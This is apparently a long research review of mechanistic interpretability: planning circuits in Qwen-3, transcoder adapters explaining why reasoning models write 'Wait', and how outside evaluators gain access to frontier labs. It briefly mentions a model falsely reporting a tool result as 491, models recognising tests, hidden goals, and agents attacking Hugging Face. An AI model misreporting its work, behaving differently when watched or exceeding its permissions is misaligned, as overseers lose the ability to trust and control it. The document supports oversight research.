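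Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that if researchers judge methods by practical proxy tasks, the methods that survive will be those that improve the score, whether or not they explain anything. Looking inside a model takes more work than changing the prompt, but both are scored the same way. One of his examples is the natural language autoencoder, which uses a language model to describe another model's activity in words. It can't show which part of the activity led to the description, and the description may include thoughts that the model never had.

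In the 491 case in Claude Opus 4.6, for example, a few lines of code comparing the tool's result with the number the model reported would catch the false report better than any attribution graph. The graph was useful for explaining why the model wrote 491. A benchmark that scored only the detection of false reports would give no credit for that explanation.

But the trap is avoidable, because DeepMind's team also accepts proxy tasks that test understanding, such as predicting what an intervention will do or finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a behaviour. Even these tasks can mislead. *Balancing rigor and utility* supports the new approach but warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the more it may drift from the real goal. The DeepMind team gives the same warning, using the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit to lying.

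### How much time the arguments assume

Google DeepMind's team wants results within about ten years. It gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, arrives within two to five years. Gao's path from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and onwards will probably take longer. One of his supporters in the comments says it could work if there are more than a few years left, or if AI systems can do much of the research.

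Short timelines are an argument against that long path, but not against all work on small models. A study of whether transcoders produce false features in GPT-2 might take only months, and a company could use the result immediately. Longer timelines wouldn't justify a project whose researchers can't tell whether it is succeeding. The DeepMind team says it would want regular feedback even if the technology were 20 years away.

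The two sides also make different guesses about what advanced AI will look like. DeepMind's team expects that if timelines are short, the first truly dangerous systems will resemble current language models. On that view, current frontier models are the best thing to study, but most outsiders can't examine their internals. If Gao is right that the systems will be very different, frontier models lose some of their advantage over small ones, though his argument doesn't show that small models would be any closer. Researchers can already measure how far findings carry over between the model sizes available today.

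### Projects that both sides would support

The bracket experiment already meets both standards. Gao and colleagues explained a circuit in detail and used it to predict a mistake in models they had not analyzed. One of the DeepMind team's examples of a good proxy task is testing a researcher's understanding with handmade inputs. An outside group could repeat the experiment with other circuits from the released models and test whether larger open models make the predicted mistakes. Each failed prediction would help show where small models stop resembling large ones.

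Researchers could also use the sparse models to test circuit tracing. They could train transcoders of different designs on the string-closing model and check whether each attribution graph recovers the path through the two neurons. The reference circuit is not perfect ground truth, because researchers found it by pruning, but they can inspect every weight in it. To satisfy the DeepMind team, they would then have to show that the best design also helps with a useful task on a more capable model.

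A third project could use bridges to change when an open chat model refuses requests. A group would build a sparse twin of the model, trained only on requests that the model might refuse. If the twin gave more precise control than a simple steering vector, Google DeepMind's team would have its practical result and Gao would have a circuit to examine. The published bridges connect models with only four layers, so the group would first have to get bridges working on larger models.

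Both sides also value research on superposition. DeepMind's team says the subject has stayed relevant for years and across different model designs, and Gao and colleagues propose using bridged models to study it.

Gao and the DeepMind team would probably disagree about a proposal to spend three years explaining a model the size of GPT-1. Gao would judge the project by how much of the model the researchers could explain under increasingly strict tests. The DeepMind team would want the explanations to be useful for something well before the three years ended.

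## Latent planning in Qwen-3 and the growing distance from frontier models

Some companies publish the same model design in several sizes, as Alibaba does with Qwen-3. This lets researchers measure how far findings from small models carry over to larger ones. Hanna and Ameisen traced five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to see whether they plan ahead as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to when it writes a rhyme.

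### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen call planning "latent" when a model does it without writing the plan down. Their definition has two conditions, forward planning and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to output that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to the planned one.

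In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might already have an "Austin" feature active at "Texas". If switching that feature off stopped the model from writing "Austin" later, that would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the feature also helped to produce "is", which is unlikely, since a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

Most earlier studies used a weaker standard. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict a model's later words from its current activity. But a probe could also predict the later output of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of these studies, in which a model continues a story by introducing an animal. For Llama-3 8B, their probe predicted the animal fairly well from almost any layer. They then replaced all the activity at the prompt's last token with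 activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. None of the models they tested switched to that animal in more than 10% of cases, so the probes had mostly picked up information with little influence on the choice.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an", the model needs some information about the profession before it writes the article. Hanna and Ameisen built 458 prompts of this kind, 105 of which require "an". A model that always wrote "a" would get 77% right, so Hanna and Ameisen scored the two articles separately.

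The researchers built two similar tasks. In one, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is", because one dog remains. In the other, a Spanish description of an object or animal should continue with "el" or "la", depending on the gender of the noun that names it.

| Task | Less common answer | How often models gave it when it was correct |
|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | "an" | Never at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, rising through 4 and 8 billion, above 80% at 14 billion |
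| "is" or "are" | "is" | Failure at 0.6 and 1.7 billion, just below chance at 4 billion, always from 8 billion |
| "el" or "la" | "la" | Better in larger models, but never above 60% |

The small models could subtract when they had to write the answer, but they failed on "is" because they did not use the answer to choose the verb. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb, even the smallest models gave the right number, including after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

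In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph for the accountant prompt, features for accounting activate features that promote the word "accountant", and these activate features that promote "an". To test this on many prompts, Hanna and Ameisen searched automatically for planning features. A feature counted as a planning feature if it was active on "is", the last word of the prompt, and either promoted the planned word or fired on it in at least five of its ten strongest examples.

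Setting these features to zero on prompts that a model had got right lowered the probability of "an". Multiplying them by five on prompts that a model had got wrong raised it sharply. Neither change had much effect where the answer was "a", which the models tend to write anyway. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation than planning, that the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly because the direction it writes happens to resemble the one for "an". They changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the planning features did harm as often as good, so most of the influence must pass through intermediate features. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single expression, but that explains "there is 1 dog left" less convincingly.

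The graphs also suggest something the scores alone would not show, that the planning mechanism seems to be partly in place before the behaviour becomes reliable. Boosting the planning features worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models too. These models had far fewer planning features active when they failed on "an" prompts than when they succeeded. The two smallest models seldom had any, and the 14-billion-parameter model had many whether it was right or wrong. A shortage of transcoder features in the small models probably doesn't explain the difference, because every transcoder had 163,840 features per layer, which gave the small models more features relative to their size.

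### Rhyming without much planning

To test rhyming, Hanna and Ameisen had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, then asked each model to write a second line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

The larger Qwen models rhyme differently from Haiku, which chose a word at the line break and built its second line towards it. The Qwen models usually begin the second line with little planning. As the line nears its end, features that detect this direct attention back to the last word of the first line, which brings over features for the sound to match. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", and the "-ayed" features reached the second line only about halfway through.

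Interventions support this account. When the researchers boosted the features that signal an approaching line end early in the second line, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens too soon. When they suppressed the features that mark the end of the first line, rhyming accuracy on couplets that the models had previously completed correctly fell below 20% in all but the smallest model.

To look for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then ended their lines with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words in the middle of the line also changed, by more than random sampling would explain. To test whether these words prepared for the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the original and the altered line and had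 the model complete each one under the same intervention. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so they found no strong sign of backward planning, in which a model chooses earlier words to suit the planned ending.

The researchers found hints of planning over shorter distances. A few of the 14-billion-parameter model's graphs contained a feature for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers boosted this feature in the middle of a children's story, the model wrote that a girl "saw a cat in the night" rather than that she saw a cat and followed it. Larger models adapted their wording in this way more often. But such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the results depended on the strength of the boost.

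### What a series of sizes adds

A group that traced only the 1.7-billion-parameter model would have found almost no planning and might have concluded that Qwen models don't plan. Much circuit-tracing research uses models about that small. Failing to find a mechanism in one of them is only weak evidence that a larger model lacks it.

A series of models can also show at what size the mechanism appears and in what order its parts develop. In Qwen-3, forward planning improves before backward planning. Performance became reliable at 8 billion parameters for "is" and at 14 billion for "an", but at no traced size for "la", so planning in general has no single starting size. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan task by task, starting with the tasks that are common and matter most for predicting text.

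They also suggest a reason planning comes late. In ordinary training, a model always predicts the next word from the correct text so far. Even if it would have chosen "a", it is given "an" before predicting the next word, so its own wrong choice never affects what follows. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from what it has written itself, which may encourage planning more. If so, a production model with a lot of reinforcement learning could plan more than its size alone would suggest, and extending the Qwen trend to larger models would underestimate how much it plans.

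This work took little compute once the transcoders existed. Hanna and Ameisen say the experiments take about one day on a single Nvidia H200, with about 3 terabytes of disk space. But they traced only one model family, in five sizes. The largest had 14 billion parameters because they had no transcoders for larger models, so they could test the 32-billion-parameter model only by its behaviour.

### Open models are months behind in capability

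The distance between these models and the frontier is shortest when measured by capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark scores into a single index. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

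Outsiders can therefore download models much more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in Anthropic's best-known tracing study. Claude 3.5 Haiku scores about 128 on Epoch's index, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores about 152.

Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, published in October 2026, and one of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post from the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Adjusting Epoch's average by that factor would give a gap of nearly eight months. The post also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who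 run them often reach open models through outside hosting services, which may degrade the models.

Even a lag of eight months is shorter than many academic projects, but it may not stay that short. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho describes the capability lag of open models as roughly constant, although the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. He doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can fully make up the difference through efficiency. The lag also depends on which companies keep publishing weights, and several have changed their policy in one direction or the other.

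### Transcoders cover much smaller models

Researchers can't necessarily trace a model just because they can download it. The weights of Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, have been available since 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has about 1,050 billion parameters, according to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*. That is about 39 times as many as the largest model in Gemma Scope 2, which has 27 billion.

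That ratio exaggerates the difference in one respect, because Mistral Large 4 is a mixture of experts and uses only about 52 billion of its parameters for each token, roughly twice as many as Gemma. But different tokens use different experts, so a full set of transcoders would have to imitate all 128 experts in each expert layer.

Memory is a problem even before anyone trains a transcoder. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Mistral Large 4 take up more than a terabyte, compared with 27 gigabytes for the Gemma model. The examples in Mistral's documentation all use eight graphics processors, but the original circuit-tracer needed the whole model to fit on one.

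Hanna and Ameisen write that open circuit research on models above 8 billion parameters is still rare, and that work on feature circuits is even rarer because large models lack open transcoders. Tracing neurons instead of features avoids this problem, and *ADAG* has already done so on Qwen3 32B. But Qwen3 32B is only about a thirtieth the size of Mistral Large 4. So although open models have stayed within months of the frontier in capability, most models that outsiders can trace are far behind the best open ones.

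### From single tokens to long tasks

Companies increasingly use frontier models as agents that do long tasks by calling software tools and reacting to the results. An attribution graph explains one token, usually after a short prompt. Even a mathematical answer can run to 13,000 tokens, each of which would need its own graph. Most of these graphs would be uninteresting, and together they still might not explain why the model took a particular approach.

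Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting the graph from something broader than a token. A researcher could find a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to an action, such as refusing a request, and trace what contributes to it, but little published work does this.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford and the research training programme MATS, instead traces only what changed when a model learned to reason at length. It compares the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a version that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples from its much larger reasoning model, R1. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps, often including doubts and rechecks, before it answers.

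An ordinary transcoder imitates a whole MLP. A transcoder adapter T imitates only the difference that the extra training made:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_reasoning(x)

Training updates only T and leaves the base MLP frozen. Hu and colleagues trained one adapter for each of the 28 layers. Each adapter had 8,192 features, a twentieth as many as a Qwen-3 transcoder. An average of 0.1 to 10 features per layer were active on each token, depending on how strongly training penalised activity, compared with the usual 20 to 200 for a full transcoder.

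To see how much the adapters captured, the researchers replaced the reasoning model's MLPs with the base model's, first without the adapters and then with them. They counted how often each version's most likely next token differed from the original reasoning model's.

| Version | Different next token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, with the sparsest adapters | 13.6% |
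| The same, with the densest adapters | 9.2% |
| The same, with the MLPs themselves retrained | 8.5% |

With adapters, the model stayed coherent for thousands of tokens. Its answers were about as long as the reasoning model's, and it typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained from the extra training. Without the adapters, it showed little sign of reasoning, so the changes outside the MLPs were not enough to produce reasoning.

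A replacement can match a model's output well but its internal computation badly, as the fine-tuned transcoders on GPT-2 did. Hu and colleagues faced the same risk because they also trained their adapters partly on output. To address it, they added the kind of training that Gao and colleagues used for their bridges, in which computation switches between the model and its copy. They then replaced only some of the layers and found that the error was always smaller than when they replaced all of them. If later adapters had merely been correcting earlier ones, removing some should have increased the error. When they left the bridging step out of training, errors under partial replacement rose substantially.

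### Why the model says "Wait"

The team gave the model with adapters a competition problem that asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. After about 1,100 tokens, the model correctly concluded that the bases are 21 and 49 and sum to 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait".

The largest contributions in the graph came from features that promote words such as "Wait". These received input from features that fire only on the formatting around the prompt, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. The "70" made no meaningful contribution, and the graph contained no adapter feature for checking or uncertainty, although one might expect "Wait" to come from the model doubting or checking its answer. Graphs for other uses of "Wait" looked similar.

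The graph contains only features that the extra training added. The base model appears only in the connections among these features and the words of the text, so a check that the base model could already perform would not have its own node. The result shows that the training did not add a visible checking step in the MLPs, but the model may still check its work.

Hu and colleagues tested the explanation on complete responses. Among about 229,000 adapter features, they found 4,812 that promote words of hesitation and 811 that respond to the formatting, together 2.4% of the total.

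| Change | Uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All adapter features present | 5.5 |
| Hesitation features removed | 1.5 |
| Hesitation and formatting features removed | 0.5 |
| Only formatting features added to the model without adapters | 0.2 |
| Only hesitation features added | 1.5 |
| Both added | 8.2 |

The last three rows show that the two groups have a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, as the graph had suggested. This is better evidence than "wait" becoming rarer without the features that promote it, which isn't surprising.

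Removing both groups also cut the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of difficult competition problems. Suppressing the same features in the real reasoning model also shortened its responses and slightly reduced their accuracy. Much of the model's visible hesitation therefore seems to contribute little to its answers, at least on these tests.

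This partly explains behaviour over long outputs. The researchers formed a hypothesis from a graph of one token, then tested it over thousands of tokens. But the model has 7 billion parameters, works on its own without tools and learned to reason by imitating a larger model's transcripts. Hesitation might be better justified in a model that learned by trial and error. The imitation is also incomplete. According to Epoch, this model scores 49.1% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1. And the adapters do not explain changes in attention.

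The method may still scale better than full transcoders because it has to describe only what training changed, though this is an inference from one pair of models. The method also needs the weights from before and after that training, which a company is more likely to have for its own models than to publish.

### Which findings should last as models grow

Faults in the tracing method seem the most likely findings to carry over from small models to larger ones. The sparsity penalty favours narrow features, and freezing attention leaves it partly unexplained. There is no reason to expect a larger model alone to fix either fault, though a change of method could.

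Some rules for how the resources needed for tracing grow with model size can also be extended to frontier models without testing, because they are arithmetic. For example, the number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the model's depth. Estimates of how many features or training tokens a large model needs are much less certain, since they depend on how the model represents things.

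Trends across sizes are more informative than results from one size, but extending them is riskier than using arithmetic. The Qwen-3 results suggest that larger models will plan more. Haiku's rhymes are consistent with this, but they can't confirm that planning increases with size, because Haiku's parameter count is secret and its training was different. The direction of the trend is more believable than any size threshold, because the threshold differed between simple grammar tasks.

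Particular circuits are the least dependable guide to larger models. Anyone who had used the rhyming circuit in Qwen-3 to describe Haiku, for example, would have been wrong. Some circuits do recur. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin look similar in Gemma-2-2B and in Claude. But nobody could have known that from the Gemma graph alone, so researchers should treat a circuit in a small model as a hypothesis about larger ones.

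Outsiders can test the planning trend further on the Gemma 3 models that Gemma Scope 2 covers. The largest is nearly twice the size of the biggest Qwen model that Hanna and Ameisen traced. If backward planning also becomes stronger with size in Gemma, the trend is less likely to be peculiar to Qwen. Something other than size probably explains much of the Qwen trend if planning is just as common in the smallest Gemma models.

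## Getting outside researchers access to production models

Even a clear planning trend in Gemma would not show how a production model plans, because someone has to trace the production model to find that out. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that a few outside evaluators would work inside the company, under terms that determine how much of a model they can examine.

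### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. CNA reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They can publish findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without its approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

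METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

The restriction that matters most for circuit tracing is the one on the model's architecture, meaning how many layers it has, what they contain and how they connect. News reports differ on what this restriction covers. According to CNA, METR has no access to architecture, customer data or legally privileged information. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes the announcement closely, also lists architecture details among the things employees may not share with the team. But a shorter report, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*,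 says Anthropic can redact "certain model architecture details" from METR's publications, which would imply that METR can see them, though both restrictions could apply.

### Whether METR could trace a circuit

CNA and Infobae don't mention weights, transcoders or attribution graphs, so we can only infer from the general terms of METR's access whether it can trace Anthropic's models. Anthropic used an attribution graph when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February, so it has the tools. If its risk assessment teams can use them, METR probably can too. If only the interpretability researchers can, METR would have to ask one of them to trace a prompt. That seems possible, because Infobae reports that employees can share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

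METR would find it much harder to build its own version without knowing the architecture. It would need to know where the MLPs are and what goes in and out of them to train transcoders, and how a signal passes from one layer to the next to compute the edges. Even a finished graph normally places each feature in a layer, so someone who saw enough graphs could estimate the model's depth. Anthropic could merge the layers into broad bands before sharing a graph, but then METR couldn't repeat the calculation.

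If METR can't see the architecture, it might be able to request and examine graphs but not rebuild them. If the restriction applies only to publication, METR could do the whole analysis but might have to leave the layer numbers out of its report. METR has promised to describe the scope and limits of its access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

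The 491 case in Opus 4.6 would be a good place to start. METR could choose in advance how strongly to suppress the "ends in 91" feature, ask Anthropic to apply the suppression, and publish whether the model then reported 492. If an Anthropic employee ran the test, METR could do this without learning the model's architecture.

METR may have more urgent things to do. Its 2026 updates are mostly about risk reports, evaluations of new models and tests of the systems that companies use to monitor their AI agents. Six people with access to a whole company could study many questions, and they could probably answer most of them faster from transcripts and interviews than from attribution graphs.

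### How redactions limited a METR report

On 5 November, METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It had studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the rate of improvement had roughly doubled in a year, but redactions limited how it could present more detailed estimates.

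ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says this project began well before the embedded evaluators and is separate from them. He accepts that Anthropic redacted a lot and made METR's work harder to check, but argues that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could have shown others how to go faster.

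Redactions on that scale would do more harm to a circuit-tracing study. Readers can make some use of an overall growth rate without seeing the data behind it, but to judge a claim about a circuit they need to know which features the graph contains, what text they fire on, and what happened when someone switched them off. If METR could publish only that it agreed with Anthropic's reading of a graph, readers would have a second organisation's judgement but couldn't check the evidence themselves.

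### Goodfire's interpretability work at OpenAI

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, OpenAI named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have traced circuits in open models. Goodfire studied the greater-than task in GPT-2, and Transluce researchers helped trace neurons in Llama.

Goodfire's assignment comes closest to circuit tracing on a production model. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to analyse the internals of models, in order to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. OpenAI doesn't list circuit tracing among the methods, but Goodfire would almost certainly need access to at least the activations to analyse internals.

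The work may not amount to an independent check. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI had also explored buying Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic. These ties don't make Goodfire's findings wrong. But when a company hires an interpretability firm to improve its training, it gets skilled help, and the public doesn't necessarily learn whether the company's own explanations are correct.

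The other three assessors have different jobs. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour.

OpenAI says that assessors receive some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Access to checkpoints may not be enough for circuit tracing, because it may not include the model's weights. OpenAI describes METR's access as "sampling" checkpoints, which means running them to see what they produce, and METR could do that without seeing the weights.

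Critics say the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and chooses which employees Apollo's team may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

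### The UK AI Security Institute loses early access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first letting the UK AI Security Institute test it, although it had given similar US organisations access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

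It may have happened again three weeks later, on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two new GPT-6 models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. METR, based in California, published a summary of its own pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 the day it launched.

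The institute still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that it was talking daily with Anthropic and other companies. He also wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1 when it came out.

If a government institute with long-standing arrangements can lose early access to a model, a university group can't count on keeping its access. Access could depend as much on a group's location as on its skill. Much of the outside work on circuit tracing comes from groups in Amsterdam, Tübingen, Toronto and Shanghai, all of which a US-only rule would exclude. A research programme that depends on one company's model could therefore end for reasons unrelated to the research.

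Companies currently grant this access voluntarily. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reported in early December that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a second essay on pacing AI development, listing five things legislation should include. A legal right of access would be harder for a company to withdraw, though the reported White House request suggests that governments may restrict access too.

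### What different forms of access permit

An outside researcher doesn't necessarily need a desk at the company or a copy of the weights.

| Form of access | What the researcher could do | What the company still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | Work with the company's researchers on an agreed project | The project, the models it uses and what the fellow may publish |
| Queries to features or graphs | Trace new prompts and run the interventions on offer | The transcoders, the labels and the calculation |
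| Remote execution of code | Try new methods on the model without holding its weights | Which operations run and which results leave the server |
| On-site work with weights | Train transcoders, trace circuits and intervene freely | Who gets in, for how long, and what they must redact |

Fellowships already exist, but they don't always involve a production model. The Anthropic Fellows who wrote circuit-tracer received mentoring and computing power, but they published their results on open models. Anyone can use circuit-tracer without the company's permission.

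A query service for a production model could look much like Neuronpedia. The researcher would send a prompt, the company would compute the attribution graph, and the researcher would choose features to suppress or amplify. Outsiders could check whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in poems that Anthropic didn't choose, or count how many of a graph's predictions are correct. They would still depend on the company's transcoders, so they couldn't test whether a different transcoder design would produce a different explanation.

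Haiku would be a sensible model to start with, because its transcoder already exists and a rival would learn less from it than from a current flagship. The service would still need limits. The virtual weights in a graph come partly from the model's own weights, so a user who collected enough virtual weights might learn something about the architecture.

Outside researchers can do the most when they work on site, but they may have very little time there. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site in total, and so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

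Such a visit would leave time for only a little circuit tracing. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours. Lindsey and colleagues report that getting the overall picture from a graph takes up to two hours, and at that rate the visitors could study 72 prompts. If a quarter of the graphs gave satisfying insight, as in the Haiku study, they would understand about 18, with no time left for interventions. This assumes that the company had trained the transcoders before they arrived.

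### Remote execution with NNsight and NDIF

NNsight is an open-source Python library for examining and changing a model's internal activity. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a US research service that runs NNsight experiments on large open-weight models. Suppose a researcher wants to know how suppressing one direction in layer 20 affects the answer to the Dallas prompt:

1. The researcher writes the experiment on a laptop, using an outline of the model that has the names of its layers but not its weights.
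2. NNsight records the requested operations and sends them to NDIF.
3. NDIF runs the model on its own graphics cards and carries out the operations when the computation reaches layer 20.
4. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher asked to keep, such as the new probability of "Austin".

Many researchers can share one running copy of the model, so none of them has to pay for the hardware to hold it. The 2024 paper that introduced the two systems surveyed research on model internals, and 60.6% of the papers it covered still used weaker models. More capable open models were available, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Hosting a large model is expensive, and researchers tend to use models that others have already built tools for. The survey came before circuit-tracer and Gemma Scope 2, so the share may have changed.

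NDIF serves open models, but a company could run a similar system for a production model. The company would have to be stricter than NDIF about what the system sends back, because researchers could use unrestricted code to extract the weights. It would also have to decide how much of the architecture to reveal, since a researcher can't request layer 20 without knowing that the model has one. The company could use made-up names for the layers, but researchers would need to know more about the architecture to compute exact virtual weights.

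Training transcoders remotely is harder than running a single intervention. A production model's recorded activations would probably be too large to send to researchers, so the training would have to run on the company's servers, and the company would have to supply the computing power as well as the model. Tracing neurons would not require this training, so the method that Arora and colleagues tested on Llama may suit remote access better than transcoders.

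### Proposals for deeper access

Evaluators published several proposals in September and October 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses the model internally. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour less informative. Apollo connects this problem to its separate argument for deeper white-box access, which lets evaluators examine a model's internals as well as its answers.

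Mother Jones quotes METR's proposal that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. That would include training code. A group with this access could probably trace circuits if those employees can.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The assessments would cover model alignment, the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, and the agents' permissions and security controls. Circuit tracing would fit under alignment, but it would have to compete with quicker methods for the evaluators' time.

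Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Circuit tracing would suit this design well. An evaluator could use a few interventions to try to disprove a specific claim such as "Opus 4.6 reported 491 because of its earlier calculation." A claim like "Opus 4.6 has no hidden goals" is much too broad to test this way, because circuit tracing misses most of what a model does.

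### Reasons to press for access

The best reason to give outside researchers access to production models is that they could check companies' findings independently, especially in cases like 491, where a company drew a reassuring conclusion from its own graph. Work on open models can show how often circuit tracing goes wrong in general, but not whether it went wrong in that case.

One could reply that companies also choose their evaluators. To limit this problem, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to admit several evaluators with different views. It also says that evaluators should keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the company. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, Scripps News reports, although AI companies give it access to their models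 and let it use them for free. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may still hesitate to criticise its host, so it helps if a second group can repeat the work.

Another argument for access is that some behaviour appears only in frontier models, or only while a company is training them. No study of GPT-2 would have revealed the switches into Russian and Arabic in early versions of Opus 4.6. But outsiders don't always need a company's model to study training. Ai2, a non-profit that develops open models, reports that Goodfire used Ai2's fully open post-training data and code to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Such a project can show which parts of the training record are worth asking a company for, though it can't explain behaviour that only a frontier model has.

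### Secrecy, security and the cost of applying

Circuit tracing by outside researchers conflicts directly with companies' wish to protect their trade secrets. A source told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. An attribution graph is a good example, since it describes how the product works. An evaluator could agree to publish less in exchange for examining more, as in METR's agreement, but other researchers would then learn little from the work.

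Outside access also gives thieves more ways to break in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they got no sensitive information. These incidents are a good argument against sending weights to outside groups, but a weaker one against on-site work, which GovAI says can provide deeper access under stronger security controls, or a query service, which doesn't share the weights.

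Access is scarce as well. METR and Apollo are both specialist organisations; METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo will have six at OpenAI. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Few university labs could compete with it for a place or spare staff for months of negotiation.

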